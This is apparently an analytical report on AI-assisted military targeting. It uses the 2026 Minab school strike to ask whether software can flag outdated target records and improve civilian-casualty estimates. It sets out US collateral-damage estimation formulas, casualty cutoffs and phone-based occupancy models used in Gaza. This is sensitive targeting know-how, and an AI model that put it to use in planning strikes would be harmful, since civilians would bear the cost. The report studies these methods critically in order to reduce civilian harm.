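A search can return no matches because there are no civilians nearby, but also because nobody recorded a school there, a site's entry has the wrong coordinates, or the site lies just outside the search radius.

Ordinary homes are the largest gap. The Joint Chiefs of Staff put civilian housing in their less sensitive category of protected sites, and the core codes that staff use to start a list don't include it. A check against a list built only from those codes would not have flagged the family home in Kabul where the drone killed Zemari Ahmadi and his relatives. A customer can add housing data to Palantir's check, but in a city it would then flag almost every target. Temporary uses of buildings, such as lessons in a basement or displaced families sheltering in an empty factory, are even harder to flag.

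Geairon warns that software can create an illusion of control, because the person deciding cannot see harm that the data leave out. Her example is the informal routes used by aid workers, which databases often omit. The danger is probably greatest where records are sparse, since those places produce the fewest matches and so look the safest.

Careful wording would reduce this risk. The screen could replace the green tick with a message that there is no listed site within 300 metres, that the search did not include housing, and that the local entries are four years old. If analysts have never surveyed a town, the screen should show that there is no data, so the planner knows that someone still has to check for protected sites.

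## Can software challenge an outdated or mistaken identification?

A search of the no-strike list works only if the records behind it are right. A more ambitious check would detect errors in a target's own record, whether analysts misjudged the place from the start or it has changed since. The best test case so far is the strike on a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. The building had once belonged to a naval base, but satellite images had shown for years that it no longer did. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of the inside account comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

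### How a school stayed on the target list

The Shajarah Tayyebeh school stood on the same block as buildings used by the navy of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the school building inside the naval compound. By 2016 a fence ran between them. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) reports that the watchtowers had gone and that the school had three public entrances, a sports field and blue and pink walls. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post report, dates the wall to 2015 and mentions a play area visible on Google Earth by 2017. In 2022 more walls went up around a medical clinic, leaving the original military site divided into a base, a school and a clinic.

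At least one American analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to the official target database, and the information never reached commanders. The Los Angeles Times uncovered this, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. US Senator Kaine (2026) complained in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target after the analyst's warning. Such reviews can be worse than none, because they make an old mistake look recently confirmed.

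The official target database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees. It dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. In 2018 the agency began work on a more automated replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS). Defense One (2024) reported that MARS would become fully operational about a year late, and The Decoder now reports that the transition is years behind schedule. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database.

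Every target in the database has an identification number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the agency responsible for the Minab site was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for the Middle East. The same person said the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the analysts. Before the war, the DIA concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea more than on Iran's navy, according to The New York Times (2026). Then President Trump made the navy a top target, and planners needed entries that analysts had had little reason to update.

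### The warnings before the war

CNN reported in July that senior Pentagon officials pressed their subordinates for targets shortly before the war and for weeks after it began. 袁 (2026), in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, summarises that report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Analysts were short of time, so they first updated the records of missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets, which posed the most direct threat to US forces. Lower-priority sites, including the school, had to wait, and some of their records were ten years old.

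Both MIDB and MARS carried warnings that staff had to update the information on Iranian targets before using it. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports, citing two people, that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" and that this decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. In CNN's description, quoted by Common Dreams, the messages notified senior officials that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". The accounts don't specify whether the warnings applied to particular sites or to the Iranian entries in general. This matters because a commander can act more easily on a warning about one building than on a warning about a whole country.

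The optional vetting step could also have exposed the mistake. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested formal vetting. Three people familiar with US vetting told the Post that older targets may not have received an updated review because the operation was so fast and large.

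### The strike and the death toll

The missiles hit during morning lessons, when between 170 and 264 pupils were present. They were Tomahawks, cruise missiles that neither Iran nor Israel has. A UN fact-finding mission said two struck the school, while Just Security describes three strikes on the compound. After the first impact, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room. Just Security asks whether anyone looked at the result of the first strike before the later missiles arrived, or whether all the missiles had been programmed in advance.

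The UN mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). This matches the minimum count by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died, but did not present this as a final count. Iranian figures also vary. *Schools Under Fire* cites the Iranian authorities' figure of 156 deaths, but the authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died. State media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died, 182 in all, according to Cohen. Human Rights Watch matched some names on lists of the dead to names and ages on body bags and caskets, which supports those entries but doesn't establish the total.

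### The unpublished investigation

Trump first blamed Iran for the strike on the school, but by 11 March a preliminary military inquiry had found that the United States was responsible and that CENTCOM officers had created the target coordinates from outdated DIA data. People briefed on the inquiry could not yet say why officers had used old information or who had failed to verify it, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*.

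Normally the DIA would then have examined all the relevant imagery and intelligence in the third stage of a battle damage assessment. Cohen's sources say that staff finished the first two stages within a week but that nobody had ordered the third by early July. A US official, however, said that an independent investigation replaced the third stage. A general from outside CENTCOM led the investigation and submitted a version of the report in April. The official attributed the delay since then to the need for further study of failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

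According to Cohen's sources, CENTCOM allowed only a handful of officers to see what the investigators had learned from interviews. If this is right, most of the people planning further strikes on Iran were using the same databases without a full account of how those databases had failed.

On 13 October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for the report's release date. Two days later Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have been released. The public therefore still lacks the military's own account of who approved the target, what the warnings contained and what Maven displayed.

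Lawyers disagree about how serious the violation was. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. In a March analysis, Just Security considered a war crimes conviction unlikely on the facts then known, because prosecutors would have to show intent. It found a separate breach of the duty to verify targets, since the school was a fixed site and public images showed its new use. It also thought that commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible unless someone had specifically warned them about the misclassification. CNN later reported a warning that the data were old, which goes some way towards such evidence but is less specific than a warning that the building was a school.

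### Did AI cause the mistake?

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reported in March that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. They said the naval complex came from a list the United States had compiled over decades, and that analysts then missed changes in satellite images and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than the people who maintain the lists. He adds that the military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, and much less to re-examine fixed sites it has already identified.

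Bloomberg's investigation, published in September, attributes a larger role to Maven. Sources involved in the internal review said that military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility and that Maven recommended it for the first day. Some CENTCOM staff placed too much confidence in the recommendations. Maven had also cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Civilian-harm specialists, whose numbers the Pentagon had reduced, did not assess the site.

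Some headlines blamed AI more than this evidence supports. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) lists overreliance on AI as only one of four contributing causes, alongside flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts.

The two accounts disagree less than their headlines suggest, since neither claims that the military label originated with Maven. Defense One (2026) explains that the platform generates targets by cross-referencing open sources with the DIA's databases, so a wrong entry can become a recommendation. Just Security warns that this can give an old error a "false aura of analytical confidence". An officer who sees a site on a ranked list may assume that the software has assessed new evidence, when it has only repeated the entry. Albergotti's sources spoke within three weeks of the strike, while Bloomberg's had taken part in the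 review, so Bloomberg's account of Maven's role is probably more reliable.

It is harder to say whether the strike would have happened without Maven. A former senior defense official told the Post it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list. *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* guesses that the building had an aim point in an old contingency plan, and that the military made the mistake without help from AI. If so, planners could have chosen it in a slower war too. But CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that Maven allowed ten times as many strikes in the first 24 hours as were possible before. With a tenth of the targets, analysts might have checked the school's record before the missiles were launched.

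### CENTCOM's response

After the strike, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the platform, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven, which proposes targets, can now also help check them by reassessing the intelligence behind a target, flagging inconsistencies and helping analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. CENTCOM also added more open-source information about civilian activity and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

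Maven still cannot remove a target or correct the authoritative databases. Pentagon officials present its inability to remove targets as a safeguard because commanders keep the decision. The Yeshiva World gives no figures on how many entries the new functions have flagged or how many of those flags were right. Some defense officials and outside experts still expect outdated intelligence to cause deadly errors.

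Software can look for outdated or mistaken identifications in several ways. The Minab record is detailed enough to suggest how well each would have worked, although any such test benefits from hindsight.

### Expiry dates on intelligence

The simplest method is to record when someone last confirmed each fact and set a limit on how long the confirmation lasts. Confirmation of a truck-mounted launcher's location might expire within the hour, and that of a building's function after a year. Once the limit passes, the system can show a soft alert, which the user can dismiss, or impose a hard stop, which blocks the target until someone authorized clears it.

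The right limit on the age of an identification depends on how often sites change use. Suppose 2 percent of the sites on a list change use each year. After *t* years, the share with a correct label is 0.98^*t*, or about 82 percent after ten years, so a list of 1,000 targets that nobody had checked for a decade would contain about 180 wrong labels. To keep the share of wrong labels below about 1 percent, analysts would have to reconfirm every site twice a year. The 2 percent is invented, and the true rate surely differs between a naval headquarters and a warehouse.

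The military already had a version of this method in the Minab case. According to CNN, its databases flagged the information as too old to use, but the warning failed as a check because commanders could proceed anyway. A hard stop would have forced someone to update the record, postpone the strike or take personal responsibility for the exception. Postponing might have been reasonable because analysts had ranked the site below the launchers and aircraft.

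Expiry dates also have a weakness when most entries for a country are out of date. Nearly every target then triggers the same warning, which doesn't help a busy commander choose which sites to check first. The system could rank the entries by how long ago someone confirmed them and how close they are to homes or public buildings.

If each of the repeated reviews of the school had updated the date on its entry, the entry could have looked current while the evidence behind it grew older. The software should therefore measure an entry's age from the date of the newest evidence a reviewer examined, and should reject a review that relies on the previous one. Even new evidence needs interpretation. Wes Bryant, the former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that the imagery and initial intelligence a targeting officer receives are "just the start".

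### Comparing old and new images

Change detection software compares two images of the same place. It first aligns them so that each pixel covers the same patch of ground in both, and corrects for differences in camera angle, season and light. It then marks the areas that still differ. A second program, trained on labelled examples, can suggest what has changed, such as a new wall or a missing watchtower.

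Scale is the main argument for automating this work. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its imagery. A computer can easily compare a pair of images for each of 1,000 targets.

The US military had software that could do this when it struck Minab, but used it only in certain cases. According to Albergotti, reviewers look at targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if they notice an anomaly, they commonly send the target for a computer comparison with older images. It is unclear whether anyone did so for the school. This practice is poorly suited to catching outdated entries, because a reviewer who sees only the current image and the old label has little reason to suspect a change. Running the comparison on every target would remove the need for a reviewer to suspect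 one first.

The choice of the older image is just as important. The software would have to use the image on which analysts based the original identification. The fence had been there for about ten years, so comparing images from January and February 2026 would probably have shown nothing of interest. Comparing 2013 with 2016 would have shown the fence and a new entrance, and later images would also have shown the play area. Gizmodo reports that the school's murals were visible on Google Earth at least eight years before the strike. In a picture from December 2025, people seemed to be playing in the yard.

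Newer images alone might not have prevented the mistake. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the military used seven-year-old imagery. If so, the imagery dated from about 2019, when the school already had its own wall, entrances and play area. Someone could have looked at an image showing these features and still mistaken the school for part of a naval base.

Software would very likely have found the physical changes, but a fence doesn't prove that a building has become civilian. Navies also build walls, repaint them and add football pitches inside their bases. An analyst would have had to put the clues together, as one apparently did in 2019. False alarms are also likely, since many genuine military sites gain a building or a gate over ten years. Analysts could prioritize changes that separate part of a site from the rest or open it to the street.

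### Searching for sources that disagree

A third technique looks for evidence against the target's label. The software searches other sources, such as maps, business directories, websites, social media and analysts' notes, for information about what is at the target's coordinates. A language model can extract the name and function of each place from the text, including text in Persian. If the database lists a naval facility where a map shows a primary school, the software gives the planner both entries with their dates and sources.

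Checking the target against public online information would probably have been the most effective of the techniques for Minab. The school was active on social media and had its own website, according to Reuters reporting repeated by Air Force Times. It also appeared in Iranian business listings. A website that names a school is also much easier to interpret than a new fence. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for human review.

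As with aid agencies' reports, the software has to match the website to the right building. Even the English-language reports on the strike spell the school's name in several ways, and a 100-metre error would put the school inside the base or the base inside the school. The software should therefore show the planner a map and the original text along with its conclusion.

Maven already combined open sources with DIA data to find targets, so access to public information alone was not enough. A search for signs of the IRGC might even have strengthened the wrong label, because the school may still have had ties to the IRGC's navy, though such ties would not make it a military objective. A checking system would need to list what else the building could be and report the best evidence for each possibility.

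The analyst's note from 2019 was the most valuable contradicting source because it came from someone trained to interpret the imagery. But software can find a note only if it has access to the system that holds it. Maven drew on 179 data sources at CENTCOM in 2024, according to CSIS, and has added more since, yet accounts of the investigation suggest that the people who built the target list did not have the note in front of them. Connecting the tools would have solved this problem without AI. A language model becomes useful when thousands of notes use different names for the same site, or when a remark about a new playground doesn't mention the target's identification number.

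If the search had worked, a planner would still have had to decide which source to believe. The website could be fake, or the school may have closed. At Minab the imagery, the website and the analyst's note all agreed, so a planner could probably have decided in a few minutes. When sources conflict, an analyst may need new surveillance, which would delay the strike.

### Checking that it is still the same object

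CNA's analysts proposed a fourth technique, the warning for swapped vehicles. A tracking program stores features of the vehicle, such as its size, colour and heat pattern, predicts where it should be in the next frame and looks for a match there. The program's confidence in the match drops when the vehicle passes under trees or next to a similar one. If two vehicles fit almost equally well, the program can warn the crew that it may have lost the right one, and someone can replay the video.

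Tracking software would not have helped at Minab, because buildings don't move. For fixed sites, software could instead check whether each aim point still lies inside the compound described in the database, by tracing the current walls from recent images and comparing them with the recorded boundary. At Minab, this check would have placed the school outside the naval base after 2015 and the clinic outside it after 2022. No published account of the strike mentions such a check.

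Software could also help when the coordinates and the intended target don't match. One of the Post's sources said the military had identified the school building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area and was unsure whether planners had confused it with the school. The preliminary inquiry points to an outdated label instead, but the software could treat either mistake as a mismatch between the written description and the building at the coordinates.

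A building outside the wall can still serve the base. For example, a navy might store torpedoes in a warehouse across the road. The check would show only that the old identification no longer covers the building, so an analyst would need separate evidence about it. Under the laws of war, a building normally used as a school counts as civilian if doubt remains.

### Who corrects the entry?

A flag helps only the planner who sees it unless someone also corrects the database. If the planner drops the site from today's list but the official entry still describes a naval facility, Maven can recommend the site again next month. A warning stored only in Maven would repeat the failure of 2019, when the correct information was in a tool separate from the database.

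If software could rewrite the entries itself, it could misread an image and remove a real missile site, or an adversary could change American target records by putting up a false website. It would be safer to send every flag to the agency responsible for the entry and suspend the target until a named analyst settles the question. Kaine asked Hegseth what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, and what review follows.

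This work requires skilled people. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. Software that compares every entry with current images and public records would send this small workforce many more doubtful targets, most of which would probably turn out to be military.

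## Can software improve estimates of civilian casualties before a strike?

Planners who have identified a target correctly still have to forecast how many civilians the strike will harm, and they often get this wrong. In most of the collateral damage cases that CNA reviewed, commanders had expected no civilian deaths. The forecast depends on a few inputs, such as the number of people in a building, and software could make some of them more accurate.

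### How the US method works

In their 2015 instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff divide the estimate into five levels. At each level, an analyst draws a hazard area around the target and looks for civilian buildings and gathering places inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analyst stops. Otherwise the analyst moves to the next level, which usually has a smaller hazard area and more restrictions on how to carry out the strike.

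The radius of the hazard area combines the reach of the weapon's effects with two kinds of error. Suppose 90 percent of bombs of a certain type land within 6 metres of the aim point, and 90 percent of targets lie within 8 metres of their recorded coordinates. The total error is then √(6² + 8²), or 10 metres.

Level 1 uses a single radius large enough for almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory. Level 2 narrows this to guided weapons, and Level 3 to a particular warhead. At all three levels, a person standing in the open outside the hazard area should have less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. Level 4 assumes that civilians are indoors and requires bombs to explode underground or inside the target, so that soil or walls absorb the fragments. The Level 4 radius depends on how well nearby buildings withstand blast.

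Only Level 5 produces a casualty figure. Analysts use it when the earlier levels can't rule out harm, and always when the target also serves civilians or the enemy is holding people there as human shields. For each affected building, they calculate:

casualty estimate = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The number of people comes from a population table that each regional command maintains, with separate values for homes, schools, hospitals, shops and other building types by day, by night and during special events such as religious holidays. The casualty factor is either 1.0 or 0.25. For a building near a guided bomb, it is 1.0 if any part of the building lies in the inner half of the hazard area, and 0.25 if the building reaches only the outer half.

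The analyst adds up the casualties expected in each building and compares the total with the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, the number above which approval moves to a higher commander. Under the 2015 rules, a target that exceeded the cutoff at all times of day needed approval from the secretary of defense or the president, unless they had delegated the decision. A target at or below the cutoff was rated "low", even if the cutoff was 30 and the analyst expected 30 casualties.

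Defense Daily reports that this was the limit during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Later cutoffs varied with the target, from 30 for Osama bin Laden to zero for a low-level commander. The Pentagon says it dropped the cutoff in 2018 because it was neither effective nor useful. The current instruction is classified, so it is unclear what number of expected civilian deaths, if any, now means a strike needs higher-level approval.

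### Why occupancy matters so much

A hypothetical apartment building has 10,000 square feet of floor space and 40 residents, or four per 1,000 square feet. Half the building lies inside the hazard area, the casualty factor is 1.0, and for simplicity every casualty is a death, so half of the people present would die.

The estimate is 5 deaths if 25 percent of the residents are at home and 12 if 60 percent are. With a cutoff of 10, only the second estimate requires a higher commander to decide. If the lower figure applies by day and the higher one at night, the 2015 method rates the target "low" and adds the restriction "day attack only".

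The estimate passes the cutoff of 10 deaths when more than half the residents are at home, so the planner doesn't need an exact head count. But a single figure can mislead the planner if the two occupancy rates are equally likely, because the average forecast is 8.5 deaths, below the cutoff, while there is an even chance that the true figure is above it. Software could show both possibilities and what each depends on.

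The casualty factor can change the result just as much. If the planner moves the aim point slightly, so that the building reaches only the outer half of the hazard area, the factor falls to 0.25. The estimate is then 5, even with every resident at home. It drops by three-quarters at the boundary between the inner and outer halves, although the real danger presumably declines gradually with distance.

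### What the estimate leaves out

According to the Joint Chiefs, the method doesn't count people whose presence planners can't predict, such as pedestrians and passing drivers, and it assumes that the weapon works as designed. It also omits secondary explosions because nobody can predict them consistently. Such explosions accounted for half the deaths and injuries at the strike sites in Iraq and Syria that New York Times reporters visited.

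A misidentified target makes the whole calculation misleading. The analyst has to confirm that someone has positively identified the target, but isn't responsible for identifying it. In a footnote, the Joint Chiefs say that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification.

The rules require no formal estimate for strikes with aircraft guns of up to 105 millimetres, including the kinds of cannon that gunships carry. When time is short, ground controllers and aircrews can use a simplified field version, usually given verbally, which the Joint Chiefs describe as a "degraded mode".

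The worksheet also has no line for later deaths, such as those of people who die the following week because a water pump or hospital has lost power. Specialists do model some sudden hazards, such as flooding from a damaged dam or a cloud of toxic chemicals, and add the expected casualties to the total. But a target is still rated "low" at Level 5 when the strike can't avoid damaging a power line that serves civilians, as long as nothing else nearby is at risk.

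The Joint Chiefs acknowledge these limits and tell staff never to present the result as a precise "casualty count". They also say the method should not be the sole reason to delay an attack on a lawful target.

### What AI could add

The Pentagon already uses software for much of the calculation. Its current tool, the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine, incorporated an earlier algorithm and made the process faster, according to Defense Daily. But automating the calculation doesn't correct an outdated population table.

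Phone data could help planners estimate how many people are in an area at a given time. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the Pentagon in 2003 and later advised the Dutch civilian protection group PAX, recalled that planners for the Iraq war used historical census figures. He later worked with an American university on tools that would combine data from many phones to show when people were in an area. If phone activity in an office district drops at seven every evening, planners have some reason to expect fewer people there at eight.

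Recent imagery could correct the estimate for a particular building. A detection program could count people in a courtyard or cars outside, and compare the count with those from earlier days. It would be most useful for counting the passers-by whom the method omits, if someone repeats the count just before the strike. The program can't count people behind walls, and clouds can block the view. Before the al-Jadida strike in Mosul in March 2017, bad weather prevented video surveillance of the building for two days.

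Structural modelling could replace some of the method's cruder assumptions. At Level 4, analysts classify nearby buildings by construction type, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe as time-consuming and requiring a lot of intelligence. If they can't tell the type, they enter "unknown" and use an average. A program trained on images of known buildings could suggest the type, and an engineering model could estimate the chance that each floor collapses, instead of using a factor of 1.0 or 0.25. But a building's contents matter too. A model of the al-Jadida building that included only the American bomb would have left out the explosives that caused most of the damage.

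Infrastructure models would estimate the later effects. Geairon describes how software could simulate the loss of an electrical substation by modeling the load on the grid, running different outage scenarios, and combining them with data on which services depend on the power. The software would then estimate how long the outage would last, which areas it would affect, and what would happen to water and hospitals. Energy companies and disaster planners already use similar models. If a hospital has generator fuel for two days, a one-day outage might kill nobody there, but a five-day outage could kill patients on ventilators. A commander who knew this might choose to disable a part that engineers can replace quickly.

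These models need data that wars tend to make outdated. Residents improvise repairs, share generators and find other sources of water, and Geairon notes that databases often miss such adaptations. A model that omits an improvised power line may overestimate the harm from losing the substation, but it will underestimate the harm if the strike cuts that line.

### Phone-based estimates in Gaza

Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* describes how the Israeli military has used phone data on a large scale to estimate civilian casualties before strikes. The military used a map that splits Gaza into 620 sectors, each covering a few city blocks. Software counted the active phones in each sector and compared phone and Wi-Fi use with prewar levels to estimate the share of residents who remained. Intelligence officers then assumed that people had left each building at the same rate as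 the rest of the neighbourhood. If half the neighbourhood had left, they would presume that a building that normally housed ten people contained five.

Phones can also go silent because of power and network failures, which were frequent in Gaza, and the system cannot distinguish a family with dead batteries from one that has fled. People also crowd together in wartime. If ten people stay in the building without power and ten displaced relatives join them, the model may still report five people when there are twenty. Both errors make the estimate too low. It is also unknown whether the model accounted for young children and others who may not carry phones.

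The population figures were also old. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data from the evacuation monitoring system that the Israeli military had posted online, apparently by mistake. The figures matched a ten-year-old census, and more than a quarter of Gaza's population had been born since then. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined this system and three other digital tools used in Gaza, including the Gospel, and concluded that all four appear to rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

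A New York Times investigation also found that the Israeli military often relied on a "crude statistical model" to assess the risk to civilians, according to ThePrint. In earlier campaigns, it had commonly kept a specific building under intensive surveillance. Al-Quds, summarising the same investigation, reports that some strikes came hours after the military had located the target, which gave people time to enter or leave. The military had also raised the number of civilians it was willing to put at risk, so even a correct estimate would have stopped fewer strikes than before.

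Nobody has published a measured error rate for the model. The military rarely counted the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike, so its officers couldn't measure the error either. Just Security reports that American officers and people inside the Israeli military repeatedly warned senior officials that the method was inaccurate.

Just Security argues that this practice broke the duty to take feasible precautions because the military didn't gather available intelligence before strikes or check the results afterwards. It expects Israel to answer that better intelligence was often out of reach early in the war, that a rough estimate is better than none, and that Hamas's use of human shields limited what was feasible. Those points may hold for some strikes, but they are weaker as a defence of routine practice, since Gaza is only about 25 miles long and Israeli drones watched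 it around the clock. On this view, officers used the phone estimate instead of looking at the buildings, when they could have used it to decide which ones to look at first.

Statistical estimates can be more accurate than traditional intelligence. During the Second World War, according to Just Security, Allied mathematicians used the serial numbers of captured and damaged German tanks to estimate production at 246 a month. Intelligence reports had put it at 1,400, and German records later showed 245. But the serial numbers came from the tanks themselves, whereas phone signals from a neighbourhood are only loosely related to the number of people in one building, and that relation changes whenever the power fails.

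### Do American estimates match the results?

Very little public evidence shows whether software improves these estimates, and it is unclear whether anyone systematically compares them with actual casualties. A Pentagon spokesman told Defense Daily that producing statistics on how well a particular estimation tool reduces civilian casualties was generally not practical, because so many other factors affect the outcome. The department says it updates its estimation method using weapons data and analysis of past strikes.

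Larry Lewis, who co-wrote CNA's study of AI and civilian harm, strongly disagreed, saying such statistics were both practical and necessary "in light of differences we observe between predicted and actual collateral damage outcomes". The article doesn't give the size of these differences. Garlasco said that in more than 20 years of work on the subject, he had never known the Pentagon to reconcile its forecasts with the actual deaths. He blamed the lack of on-the-ground investigations, which the NATO-led force in Afghanistan had carried out until 2015.

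The spokesman has a point that a fall in deaths is hard to credit to one tool, but comparing forecasts with results is simpler. If analysts forecast a total of 50 deaths over 100 strikes and investigators find 200, the forecasts were too low by a factor of four, whatever the reason. Investigators would still have to visit enough sites, because video from above misses people buried indoors.

The al-Jadida strike is the best-documented single comparison. Brigadier General Matthew Isler, who led the investigation, concluded that if the approving officer had known that more than 100 civilians were inside, his judgment of proportionality would have been "drastically different" and he would not have approved the strike. The records conflict on whether anyone had warned of a high risk to civilians. The case shows that the number of people inside can decide whether a strike goes ahead, but one extreme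 case can't show how far off a typical estimate is.

### Does a number inform the judgment or displace it?

The proportionality rule compares expected civilian harm with expected military advantage, so a commander can't apply it without some expectation of the harm. Supporters of better forecasts can point to Isler's conclusion that the officer was willing to weigh civilian lives but had the wrong facts. Geairon makes a related argument about infrastructure, that without a model a commander can treat the effects of a blackout as vague and uncertain. Once software has estimated that a hospital will lose power for five days, the commander can foresee that harm and has to consider it. A record of the estimate would also help investigators judge the decision later.

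A more accurate forecast doesn't always protect civilians. Garlasco notes that some estimates may be too high, and that correcting them would allow commanders to use more force. Defense Daily quotes a similar argument for recalibrating the method, which would give commanders more freedom of action where it overestimates casualties and correct the error where it underestimates them. A casualty forecast also doesn't help planners judge the value of the target, which they weigh against the expected harm. American planners in Iraq correctly counted three children on the roof of a house, then relabelled the house as a more valuable target.

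Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that a casualty cutoff can lead commanders to compare an estimate with the cutoff instead of judging the circumstances of each strike. A strike below the cutoff may then go ahead without further scrutiny. Dorsey expects AI to strengthen this tendency by producing estimates faster, in greater numbers and with an appearance of precision. Commanders who repeatedly accept these estimates may also lose practice in making the judgment themselves.

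She also points to the risk of anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first figure they hear. Suppose software first estimates 5 deaths in the apartment building, and a drone then shows families arriving with mattresses. A commander who would have guessed 15 without the software might now settle on 8.

The history of the American cutoff supports her concern. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel, told Defense Daily that it grew out of a failed attempt to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar on 7 October 2001. A drone crew had found him, but a military lawyer objected that the four people around him might be civilians, and Omar escaped. Central Command later set limits in advance, so that if the limit was six and four people were present, a general could say the strike was allowed. In Gersten's account, the limit was meant to settle the lawyers' objections, which would end the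 kind of argument that a proportionality judgment may need.

Yet commanders without a number must rely on an impression of the likely harm, which is harder for others to challenge. Sarah Holewinski, then Washington director of Human Rights Watch, defended cutoffs because they force a conversation about how many civilian casualties are acceptable before a campaign begins. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower cutoffs led to better outcomes for civilians, although he doubted that the estimates behind them were accurate. David Deptula, the retired general, objected to strict limits, arguing that a cutoff of zero went far beyond the law and prolonged the war against the Islamic State, giving the group more time to commit atrocities.

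Much of Dorsey's criticism applies more to the cutoff than to the forecast. Software could report that between 5 and 12 people would probably die, depending on how many are at home, without labelling either figure acceptable. This wouldn't remove the risk of anchoring, but it would leave the commander to decide whether the deaths would be acceptable, and might prompt someone to find out who is at home.

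Moving the decision to a higher commander doesn't guarantee more thought either. Gersten recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for authority to risk 15 civilian casualties. Austin told him to do what he thought best, and Gersten said Austin gave the same answer "100 times out of 100". A more accurate estimate would have made little difference to those decisions unless it had led either man to question the strike.

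## How accurate must an alert be, and how can that be tested?

Any check will miss some schools and flag some real barracks. Whether analysts can tolerate those mistakes depends on how often each kind occurs and how many of the targets are civilian sites.

The check's sensitivity is the share of civilian sites on the target list that it flags. Its false alarm rate is the share of genuine military targets that it flags. The base rate is the share of all targets on the list that are really civilian sites.

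### A list of 1,000 targets

Suppose 10 of the 1,000 targets on a list are civilian sites, a base rate of 1 percent. A check with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent correctly flags 9 of the 10 civilian sites and wrongly flags about 50 of the 990 military targets. Analysts receive about 59 alerts, and only about 15 percent are right. If each alert takes 30 minutes to review, the analysts need about 29 hours to review them all.

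The general formula, with sensitivity *s*, false alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*, is:

share of alerts that are right = (*s* × *b*) ÷ (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Most of the alerts are wrong because military targets outnumber civilian sites by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on military targets produces more false alerts than correct ones. The check still saves a lot of work, because to find 9 of the 10 sites by reviewing targets at random, analysts would have to review about 900 targets, which would take 450 hours.

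A list of this size is realistic, since US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran. In army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell using Maven had roughly 20 people, according to CSIS. If 20 people shared the 29 hours of review, each would spend about an hour and a half on it. An American official has claimed that language models allow the military to identify and hit 5,000 targets a day. At that pace, the same check would produce about 290 alerts a day, and each of the 20 people would spend more than seven hours a day reviewing them.

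The results depend on the base rate and the threshold. Software of this kind typically gives each target a score and raises an alert when the score is above the threshold. The table shows averages for 1,000 targets, using invented error rates.

| Scenario | Civilian sites caught | False alarms | Alerts that are right | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9 of 10 | 50 | 15% | 29 hours |
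| Only 1 civilian site on the list | 0.9 of 1 | 50 | 2% | 25 hours |
| 50 civilian sites on the list | 45 of 50 | 48 | 49% | 46 hours |
| Stricter threshold (sensitivity 60%, false alarm rate 1%) | 6 of 10 | 10 | 38% | 8 hours |
| Looser threshold (sensitivity 95%, false alarm rate 20%) | 9.5 of 10 | 198 | 5% | 104 hours |

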